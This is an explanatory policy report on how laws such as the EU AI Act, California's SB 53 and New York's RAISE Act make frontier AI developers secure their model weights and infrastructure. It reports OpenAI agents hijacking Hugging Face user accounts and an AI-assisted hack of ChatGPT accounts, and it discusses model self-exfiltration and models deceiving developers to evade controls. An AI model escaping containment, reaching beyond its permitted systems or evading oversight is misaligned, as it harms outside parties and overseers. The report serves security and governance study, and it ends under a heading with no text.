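# Enforcing information-security duties on frontier AI developers

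## What must an AI developer protect, and what does enforcing that duty involve?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer, and several laws now require developers to protect both the file and the computers they use to train and test their systems. To enforce this duty, a public body has to find out whether a company's security is good enough and act if it isn't. It can fine the company after a failure, or inspect it beforehand and order repairs. Whether fining companies after a failure is enough depends a good deal on what needs protecting and who is trying to get at it.

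### Model weights and the systems around them

A current AI model consists of a fixed structure, called the architecture, and numbers, called weights, that training adjusts little by little until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, is about protecting these weights, and much later work borrows its vocabulary. The weights are the place to start because they combine the results of everything expensive about a model: the data, the computing power and the improvements in method. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the weights, and some computing power to run the copy, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens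 (a token is a word or a piece of one).

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model's weights, so a fine can punish the loss but not reverse it. The developer still has its own file, which leaves nothing to return, and every copy works as well as the original. The filters, account bans and usage logs that restrain ordinary customers run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to a stolen copy. If the file reaches the public internet, guarding the remaining copies becomes pointless.

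The size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender, because they take up terabytes and are slow to copy. Copying a two-terabyte file through a connection capped at one megabyte a second takes about 23 days, which gives someone a chance to notice. RAND lists hardware limits of this kind among its stronger measures. The experts it interviewed argued heatedly about them, with some calling them incredibly useful and others calling them both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

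Unlike model weights, know-how can be stolen without copying large files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques and training code that make models better. These are found in source files, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, whereas a stolen training method helps a well-equipped rival with every later model it builds, but does little for anyone without the chips and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a developer who wants to protect its methods must first secure its weights, which can reveal some of those methods, and then add further measures.

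Developers must also protect the training infrastructure: data centres, clusters of linked chips, code repositories, passwords and other credentials, and the environments where they test models before release. Model weights pass through much of this infrastructure. RAND lists five settings where the weights need protection, from training and research to the public-facing service and installations run by another organisation. According to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, though the speaker expects this to become less common.

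Attackers usually combine several techniques, and the first system they breach can be far removed from their target. They got into LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, through an outdated media program on an employee's personal computer. CBS News, in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, reported that researchers from a security company called Hacktron got into some OpenAI users' ChatGPT accounts in late July 2026 through a flaw in the third-party software behind OpenAI's community forum. Some of the accounts belonged to OpenAI employees, who had connected them to internal email. Hacktron was seeking a bug bounty, the reward that companies pay to outsiders who report flaws, and it reached accounts rather than weights. But a duty that covered only the servers holding the weights would not have applied to the forum.

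### Theft, tampering and containment failure

Security at an AI developer can fail in three ways. Theft means someone copies weights, code or know-how. Tampering means someone alters the weights, training data or code, so that the developer trains or sells a model that does not behave as the developer believes it does. A containment failure means the developer's own AI agent (a model that acts on computers over many steps without a person directing each one) accesses systems without authorization.

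An intruder can use one break-in both to steal a model's weights and to tamper with them, but the two threats require different defences. A cap on outgoing traffic makes it harder to steal terabytes of data, but it does not stop a saboteur, who may only need to make a small change to the weights. To guard against tampering, the developer needs to know that the file it is running is the file it trained. RAND's study covered theft, copying and mimicry of the weights, but not their integrity or the poisoning of training data. A few of its measures still help, such as regularly comparing systems with a trusted baseline. However, a company could meet all of RAND's benchmarks and have no proof that its model had not been altered.

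In a containment failure, the harm falls on parties outside the developer. The Straits Times, in *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, reported evidence that OpenAI's agents hijacked two user accounts at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in May 2026, about two months before a larger breach there. A law that only obliges developers to keep outsiders away from the weights would not apply to such a case, because no intruder needed access to OpenAI's weights. A regulator enforcing that law would also collect the wrong evidence, such as a list of employees with access to the weights, when it needs to know which networks an agent could reach from its test environment.

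The categories overlap in one case. If a model copied its own weights to an outside computer, which specialists call self-exfiltration, that would be both a containment failure and a loss of the weights. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, therefore group theft and self-exfiltration under "containment measures". That grouping is reasonable for their purpose, but readers of company documents should check which meaning of "containment" is intended.

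### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a developer needs depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack a system can probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Resources behind one operation | Some measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
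| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Interfaces that make copying the weights hard, a programme against insider threats |
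| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

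Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The levels count employees as a threat only from SL3 upwards, and RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to an SL2 system, whose design does not account for them. RAND judged in mid-2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first revision of requirements for SL5, written with AI data centres in mind. Developers can work towards these requirements, but they still have to build a data centre that meets them.

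A regulator could not simply copy this scale into a rulebook. RAND presented its benchmarks as information for security teams and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company accused of falling short of SL4 could easily find a respectable expert to dispute what SL4 consists of. Averaging scores across security measures would not work either, because strong protection in one place does not make up for a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights somewhere else.

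RAND defined its attackers by staff and budget, but since 2024 AI tools have increasingly changed what a given staff and budget can do. Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron told CBS News that the OpenAI hack took his team less than three days and would have taken him two to three months without Anthropic's Claude models. One of those models, Claude Opus 4.8, found flaws that the team could not get it to exploit. Claude Opus 5 came out the same night, and the team broke in the next day. This is one hacker's estimate of his own work, but if it is close to typical, a system that could hold off an SL2 attacker in 2024 and has not changed since may now fail against the same person with the same $10,000.

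### What is known about the level reached

Developers do not publish the security level they have reached, and the speaker in *Security*, who made this point, could offer only a personal estimate. They do publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will manage severe risks from its models and cover security. These are hard to compare. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) note in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on a mixture of standards, from general government catalogues of security controls to RAND's own report. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was activating its "AI Safety Level 3" protections because it could not rule out that a new Claude model could help someone develop biological weapons. That level is on Anthropic's own scale and does not by itself place the company at SL3.

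Stelling and colleagues, of the organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median for risk treatment, which includes security against theft, was 21%. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Low scores still matter for enforcement, because a regulator who wants to hold a company to its own framework needs commitments specific enough for a breach to be identified. Most of the twelve frameworks repeatedly use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate".

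There is less evidence about what developers actually do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures of the lower levels and could probably begin on the third level now, but they did not find that any developer had reached it. Pedhapati said that many of the laboratories were "not doing it well", though he has an interest in saying so. By his account the same small team has also hacked Apple, Google and Facebook, so AI developers may be no worse than other technology companies. That offers little reassurance, because RAND notes that even organisations that invested heavily in security, including Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies, have suffered severe breaches.

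RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites the leak of a Meta language model in March 2023 and the leak of a model from the French company Mistral, which Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. The Hacktron episode involved unauthorised access to accounts, including staff accounts, at a third developer.

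A list this short is weak evidence that developers are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most of the groups behind advanced attacks stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Someone who copies a set of weights has good reason to keep quiet about it. The known leaks came to light because the copies turned up in public, which an intelligence service would want to avoid.

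### Why a developer might spend too little

If a criminal group steals a model that is good at breaking into computers, the developer loses some revenue and reputation. The hospitals and banks that the group then attacks also lose, but the developer does not bear their losses. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. A company that weighs the cost of security only against its own expected losses will spend less on it than the public would like. Mitch and colleagues found the same reasoning behind older American rules, including those on security at chemical plants, which were motivated partly by the danger to the more than 89 million people who live or work within two miles of a plant.

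Competition adds to the problem. Stronger security costs money, and at the higher levels it also slows research, because fewer people may access the weights and every exchange of data must be checked. A developer that accepts these delays may fall behind rivals that do not. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of frontier laboratories who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a wish not to slow down. If this account is right, even a well-meaning company might prefer a binding rule to a voluntary promise, provided it trusts the regulator to hold its competitors to the same rule.

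Opponents of regulation can argue that developers already have good reasons to protect their weights. Weights are the most valuable thing these companies own, and a company doesn't normally need a regulator to make it protect a $200 million asset. Frontier developers have money and technical talent, several have published security commitments without being legally required to, and a public breach would embarrass them in front of customers and investors. Strict standards also burden small companies more than large ones, and could slow American developers while competitors in China carry on without them. Mitch and colleagues concede that, unlike in nuclear energy or electric power, there is little precedent to show how a security lapse at a private AI company could cause great harm to society. Meta's chief AI scientist called fears about advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023, and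 anyone who likewise thinks the danger is slight will see little need for the state to intervene.

The argument that self-interest already leads developers to protect their systems is strongest for theft by a commercial rival, where the developer bears most of the loss. It is weaker when a foreign intelligence service takes a copy and uses it quietly, because the developer may not lose any customers. It is weakest for containment failures, where the direct damage is to other people's systems and the developer's own property is intact. Self-interest probably does produce a fair amount of security against attackers who threaten revenue, but it is doubtful that this is enough to stop a state.

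### The four parts of enforcement

To see what closing that gap would involve, Mitch and colleagues studied older American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records and payment cards. They found four elements in all of them and report that compliance tends to be lower when any one is underdeveloped.

- **Institutional capacity** is the legal authority, staff and expertise to run the regime. The body that oversaw the North American grid spent years with voluntary standards that some companies did not fully follow, until Congress gave it enforcement powers in 2005. The statute behind the chemical rules lapsed in 2023, and the responsible agency can no longer enforce them.
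- **Requirements** state what a company must do. They can prescribe particular measures, such as a method of encryption, or set an outcome and leave the means to the company. Prescriptive rules are easier to check but they age: the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went more than a decade without an update.
- **Verification** is how anyone learns whether a company meets the requirements. The methods run from self-certification to audits, in which someone from outside examines whether the company's security meets a stated standard and whether its claims are true. Poor verification can be worse than it looks. Some of the scanning tools that checked payment-card security missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.
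- **Sanctions** include fines, the withdrawal of a benefit such as eligibility for government contracts, and public disclosure of the failure.

Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of cases could not show which approach produces the best security, because there is so little public data on how secure the regulated companies were. The scheme is more useful as a checklist. For instance, a large maximum fine is only one part of one element, and it does little if nobody can tell when a company deserves it.

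Sanctions also differ in what triggers them. An incident-triggered penalty applies only after a security failure has happened and come to light. An inspection-triggered penalty applies when an inspection or audit finds deficient security, even if nothing has gone wrong. For example, a researcher might keep a copy of the weights on a laptop, against company rules. Under an incident-triggered penalty, the company pays nothing unless someone steals the copy, somebody notices, and the regulator can trace the theft to the laptop. Under an inspection-triggered penalty, the regulator can fine the company once an auditor finds the laptop. The regulator could also start with a corrective action plan, which lists deficiencies with a deadline for each, and fine the company only if it misses the deadlines.

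Incident-triggered enforcement is much cheaper to run, because the regulator needs no routine inspections and can concentrate on the few companies where something has visibly failed. But it depends on breaches being detected, and the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop are the most practised at going unnoticed. Routine inspection doesn't depend on detecting a breach, but it needs precise, testable requirements and inspectors skilled enough to test them. At the higher security levels, even RAND's experts could not agree on what the requirements should be.

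## Which laws require frontier AI developers to secure their models?

No law written for frontier developers names a security level, so lawmakers have so far avoided the dispute over what the higher levels consist of. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, and under its accompanying code of practice each developer chooses, within some limits, which attackers to defend against. California requires large developers to publish their own security practices and follow them. Older laws on consumer protection, personal data and company disclosure also apply to AI developers, but their drafters did not have model weights in mind, and some of these laws barely cover weights.

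| Law | Who it covers | What they must secure | Against whom | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters | The model and its physical infrastructure | Attackers the provider names, which under the code of practice must include insiders and non-state outsiders | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
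| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Unreleased model weights, by practices the developer chooses and publishes | Insiders and outsiders | California's Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Whatever the developer's published framework promises | Left largely to the developer | New York's Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
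| Section 5 of the US FTC Act | Most companies doing business in the US | Nothing by name, but companies must not deceive consumers or injure them unfairly | Not specified | Federal Trade Commission | Usually none for a first violation, then a little over $50,000 for each breach of an order |
| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data of people in the EU | Personal data | Not specified | National data protection authorities | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for poor security, or double that for breach of a basic principle |
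| US securities disclosure rules | Companies with publicly traded shares | Nothing, but they must disclose material incidents | Not specified | Securities and Exchange Commission | Varies with the violation |
| US defence contract terms | Suppliers that hold controlled government information | That information and the systems that hold it | Not specified | The contracting agency and the Justice Department | Loss of the contract, and three times the government's loss for false claims |

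### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) on the EU market. Its scope clause, reproduced with the July 2026 amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers these providers whether or not they are established in the EU. An American developer that sells in the EU is therefore covered even if all its offices and data centres are in the United States.

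The EU AI Act's security duty applies only to models "with systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, in training, and puts the number of companies above it at 5 to 15 worldwide. *Article 55* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires these companies to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under *Recital 114* (European Commission website), the duty applies whether the company offers the model on its own or builds it into a product.

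The article doesn't define "adequate". Recital 115, part of the Act's preamble, mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and gives weights, algorithms, servers and data sets as examples of what a provider could secure. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals don't create duties. Companies have to turn to the code of practice to learn what to do, and officials to learn what to look for.

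### The code of practice

The Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that they comply. Independent experts wrote the current one, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out a procedure for meeting the Act's "adequate" standard. Each company that signs must set a "Security Goal" specifying the attackers its defences are meant to stop, then put in place measures that meet the goal.

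The Security Goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors", taking into account the current and likely future capabilities of the company's models. This minimum looks roughly like RAND's SL3, which covers crime syndicates and insiders, but the Code gives no budget or team size, and a lone amateur is also a non-state outsider. The goal must cover foreign intelligence services only if the company expects them to be a threat. A frontier developer would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect this, but the developer makes that judgement first, and the Commission has to challenge it.

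The Code's appendix on security is much more specific than the Act. Among other things, a signatory must:

- keep a secure register of every device and location that stores weights it has not made public, with alerts if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device;
- encrypt the weights in transit and in storage, to at least 256-bit strength, and decrypt them only for legitimate use, into memory that does not keep them;
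- authorise each person and program with access to the weights, and check those permissions at least every six months;
- limit how fast data can leave through interfaces that touch the weights;
- run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change them.

An inspector could test most of these measures. The register, for example, would help find the forgotten copy of the weights that RAND worried about. The general measures also cover ordinary office security, where many attacks begin, and include email filtering, prompt software updates and multifactor login. But a signatory may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it may phase measures in as its models become more capable. Several measures apply only "as appropriate", including protecting weights while the model is running and outside security reviews, which the Code calls for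 only where the company's own expertise is inadequate.

The Code exempts a model if the public can already download the weights of a more capable one. This makes sense for preventing misuse, since a criminal would have little reason to steal the weaker model, but less sense for protecting know-how, because the weaker model's weights may still reveal methods its developer uses today.

The Code's security commitment mainly covers theft. It covers tampering less, though signatories must check training data for signs of tampering and protect against sabotage by insiders, who under the Code include the models themselves. For containment failures, the Code requires sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model), with the stated purpose of stopping a model from copying out its own weights. An agent that broke into another company's systems without copying out its own weights would fall mostly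 under other parts of the Code, which require the developer to assess and reduce the risks of "loss of control" and "cyber offence".

A signatory must send the AI Office a first report within five days of becoming aware that its model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the exfiltration of weights by the model or anyone else. The deadline is two days if the result is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report, even if nobody was hurt. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

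The Code's five-day deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's "involvement" in the incident. A company whose weights were stolen by ordinary hackers might argue that the model was only the thing taken and did not lead to the breach. That reading would be strained, because the same sentence refers to exfiltration of weights, but the Code could have been clearer. The larger weakness is that no deadline begins until the company notices something.

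The Commission also receives information when nothing has gone wrong. Before it puts a model on the market, a signatory must prepare a report for the AI Office that sets out its Security Goal, every security measure in place, and how far these align with recognised guidance. The Code cites RAND's report on model weights as an example. The company may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months. These reports allow the AI Office to compare several developers' security measures, which outsiders cannot do.

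### Who signed the Code

As of September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, according to the Commission's list on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant here. Neither Meta nor any large Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, was on the list. Meta had announced before the first signatures that it would not sign, Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

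A company that doesn't sign the Code is still subject to Article 55 and, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), has to demonstrate compliance by other means. For signatories, the Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. This gives officials a fairly concrete checklist for OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed. Meta didn't, so officials have to judge whether its security is "adequate" under Article 55 and respond to Meta's arguments about what that means. They could use the Code as a benchmark, but Meta could reply that it never agreed to those measures and that the Act doesn't prescribe them.

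### What the European Commission can do

Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until a year later. The Commission describes technical talks with providers as the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough (*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, 2026).

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* explains that the Commission may ask for the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a breach first. According to Mondaq, a website that publishes articles by law firms, a company that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly risks a fine for that alone, up to the same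 maximum as for poor security. Businesses that build products on another company's model can also complain to the Commission about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, through the *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Few complaints are likely to be about security, because these businesses will rarely know how a supplier stores its weights.

If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* of the Act allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or send independent experts to do so. The article mentions access through an API (the interface through which other programs use a model) and access to source code, which seems to describe testing a model's behaviour more than checking its security. The Commission interpreted the power broadly in its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* of July 2026. Under these rules, it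 may demand access to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as every level of access that the provider gives its employees. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would track what the evaluators do.

With that access, a competent evaluator could find out who can copy the weights or which networks an agent can reach. The access may not extend to the clusters a company uses to train unreleased models. The regulation mentions the infrastructure used for "hosting", and the underlying power is to evaluate a model, so a provider could dispute a request that went much further. Companies have also argued about how far the Act applies to research before release, and that dispute directly affects training infrastructure.

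The Commission's clearest power to enter business premises comes from *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, on ai-act-law.eu, which also lets officials examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. This power covers AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, but not the developer's duties under Article 55, which apply to the underlying model. It is also limited to premises in the Union. If a developer keeps its weights in an American data centre, the Commission has to rely on documents, remote access and the company's wish to keep selling in Europe.

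### Orders and fines

*Article 93* in the Commission's edition allows the Commission to request "appropriate measures" to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not with Article 55, which contains the security duty. To require a security improvement under Article 93, the Commission must first evaluate the model and reach a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Without that finding, it can negotiate with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding.

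The same article also allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", without mentioning an evaluation. Read literally, this means the Commission could take a model off the market more easily than it could order a specific security measure, such as disk encryption. In practice, the threat of removal would probably persuade a provider to improve its security, but the Commission would have to rely more on negotiation than on a clear power to impose a corrective action plan.

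In urgent cases, the July 2026 regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest protected by the Act. No incident has to have occurred, so interim measures would suit a case where an evaluator finds that a very capable model is poorly secured. However, stopping sales alone would not protect the model's weights.

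As a last step, the Commission can use Article 101 to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission must show that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, failed to carry out a measure the Commission requested, or refused access for an evaluation. A provider whose negligence leaves its security inadequate infringes Article 55 even if nothing is stolen, so the EU already has the legal basis to fine a provider for inadequate security found in an inspection.

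The provider then has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Such a case would be hard for the Commission to win if it relied only on the word "adequate". The Commission would have a stronger case against a signatory that had dropped one of the Code's listed measures without replacing it.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Its investigative steps restart the period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. Because intruders can stay hidden for years, a theft might be discovered only after the five years have passed. However, if the security failure continues, the period starts only when the failure ends, so a provider can't run out the time limit by leaving the weakness unfixed.

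### California

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its security provisions apply only to large developers, which MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, describes as those with revenue of at least $500 million. The legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future, which might require further legislation.

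Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the law's main duties. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report before they release a new model, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. In the framework, a large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company, so the description should cover tampering as well as theft.

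SB 53 requires a developer to "write, implement" and publish its framework, according to the legislature's digest of the bill, and the developer can face a penalty if it fails to follow that framework. The law sets no security standard, so the developer does not have to reach SL3 or any other level. It also doesn't have to name the attackers it expects. A company that promised modest security and delivered it would probably comply, but one with stronger security would be in breach if it fell slightly short of its own framework.

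This rewards vague promises like those Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks, and it gives lawyers advising California developers a reason to keep them vague. Supporters of the law can reply that a fixed list of measures would soon be out of date, as happened with the guidance for chemical plants, and that publication lets journalists, customers and rivals criticise a weak framework. According to the law's findings, the legislature intended "to create more transparency", and the law is more convincing as a transparency measure than as a security rule. Governor Gavin Newsom nevertheless called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

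California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 through civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster notes in *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), with a maximum of $1 million per violation. In principle, the Attorney General can act against a developer that ignores its own framework before anyone exploits the resulting weakness. But SB 53 does not create an inspectorate, so a violation would normally come to light only through a leak or an employee. The law's whistleblower protections may therefore help enforcement more than any of its other provisions.

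The reporting rule is narrower than the European one. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in a specified harm, which in the law as Newsom signed it is death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights but no one was killed or injured as a result, the developer would not have to report the theft under this clause, however serious the loss.

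The other three kinds of critical safety incident don't fill the gap. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which MultiState summarises as injury to at least 50 people or $1 billion in damage. A fall in the developer's share price does not count towards that sum. The second is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The third is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers might or might not meet this third definition, depending on how it got out. A California developer that signed the European code could therefore have to report an incident to Brussels within five days without having to report it to California.

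Two other California measures focus more on those who check developers than on developers' own duties. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed private bodies that would certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

### New York, Illinois and federal pre-emption

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's SB 53. Theft of weights was a reportable incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

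The amended Act is still stricter than California's law in a few ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. That department has long supervised banks and insurers, including their cybersecurity, so it has more experience checking companies than an attorney general's office usually has. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Outside auditors would regularly check whether developers follow their own frameworks, which California's law does not require.

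Congress could override (pre-empt) all of these state laws by passing a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal a state statute. New York was still preparing to apply its law in October 2026, when WXXI News reported that developers would have to register from November and that the law would take effect on 1 January 2027. A valid federal statute would displace similar laws in two large states as easily as a law in one, though MultiState's 2025 suggestion that two would be harder to override may be right politically.

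### How far general law reaches model weights

None of the older laws was written for AI models. A useful test for each is whether it would apply if someone stole model weights that contained no personal data.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC has used it for more than twenty years against companies with poor data security. A practice is unfair only if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The FTC can easily show injury when thieves take card numbers, but if they take a model's weights, it would have to argue that someone is likely to use the model to harm consumers later, and a court might find that too remote.

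Deception is a more promising basis for enforcement. If a developer falsely tells customers that it protects its models to a certain standard, and the claim would matter to consumers, the FTC can act whether or not the weights contain personal data. But a first case usually ends in an order to improve security, often with outside assessments for many years. Civil penalties generally follow only if the company breaks that order.

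The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "appropriate" security for personal data and notice of most breaches to the authorities within 72 hours. It does not directly protect weights that contain no personal data, but whether a given model contains any can be hard to tell, because models can memorise parts of their training text. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that its status depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. A developer that denies its weights are personal data, perhaps to avoid requests for deletion, also weakens any case that the GDPR protects them. The regulation does apply to users' conversations, so a company that keeps conversations and weights on the same system may protect the weights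 when it secures the conversations.

American securities rules apply to weights of any kind, but they only require disclosure. A company with publicly traded shares has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it decides the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The theft of a flagship model could well be material at a company that depends on it. At a company the size of Microsoft or Alphabet, the loss of one model might not be material even if it endangered the public. Developers without publicly traded shares don't have to make these disclosures.

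Contracts can be more demanding than any of these laws. The standard terms for American defence suppliers require them to apply a detailed government catalogue of controls to systems that hold controlled defence information, and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. A supplier that knowingly misstates its compliance may owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. But these terms protect the government's information, not the supplier's. If a developer trained a version of its commercial model on controlled data, the terms would cover that version but probably not the original, unless both were on the same system. A government could write a clause that covered the weights themselves, but a developer could decline the contract.

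### Voluntary commitments and the UK

AI companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, but a company that publicly claims to honour it and does not might give the FTC grounds for a deception case.

The UK has relied on voluntary rules as well. The government published the *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025, and Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) describes it as the intended forerunner of a global standard for baseline security. The code covers AI systems in general, including customer-service chatbots, so it is not aimed at the attackers that frontier developers have to worry about. One provision is relevant to containment failures, though. It says developers should give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to work,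 and should assess the risks of granting them.

In its *Government response on cyber security for AI*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology repeated a manifesto commitment to place "binding requirements" on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful systems, but the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill to do so. A frontier developer in London therefore has no specific duty under British law to secure its weights, although the UK's version of the GDPR protects any personal data it holds. If it sells its most capable models in the EU, it must still meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission's inspectors have no right to enter its London offices.

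## What have regulators done about the security failures of 2026?

By early December 2026, the European Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic two rounds of questions and had penalised neither. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents from both. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, before the European Commission sent its first formal questions.

### The incidents and who noticed them

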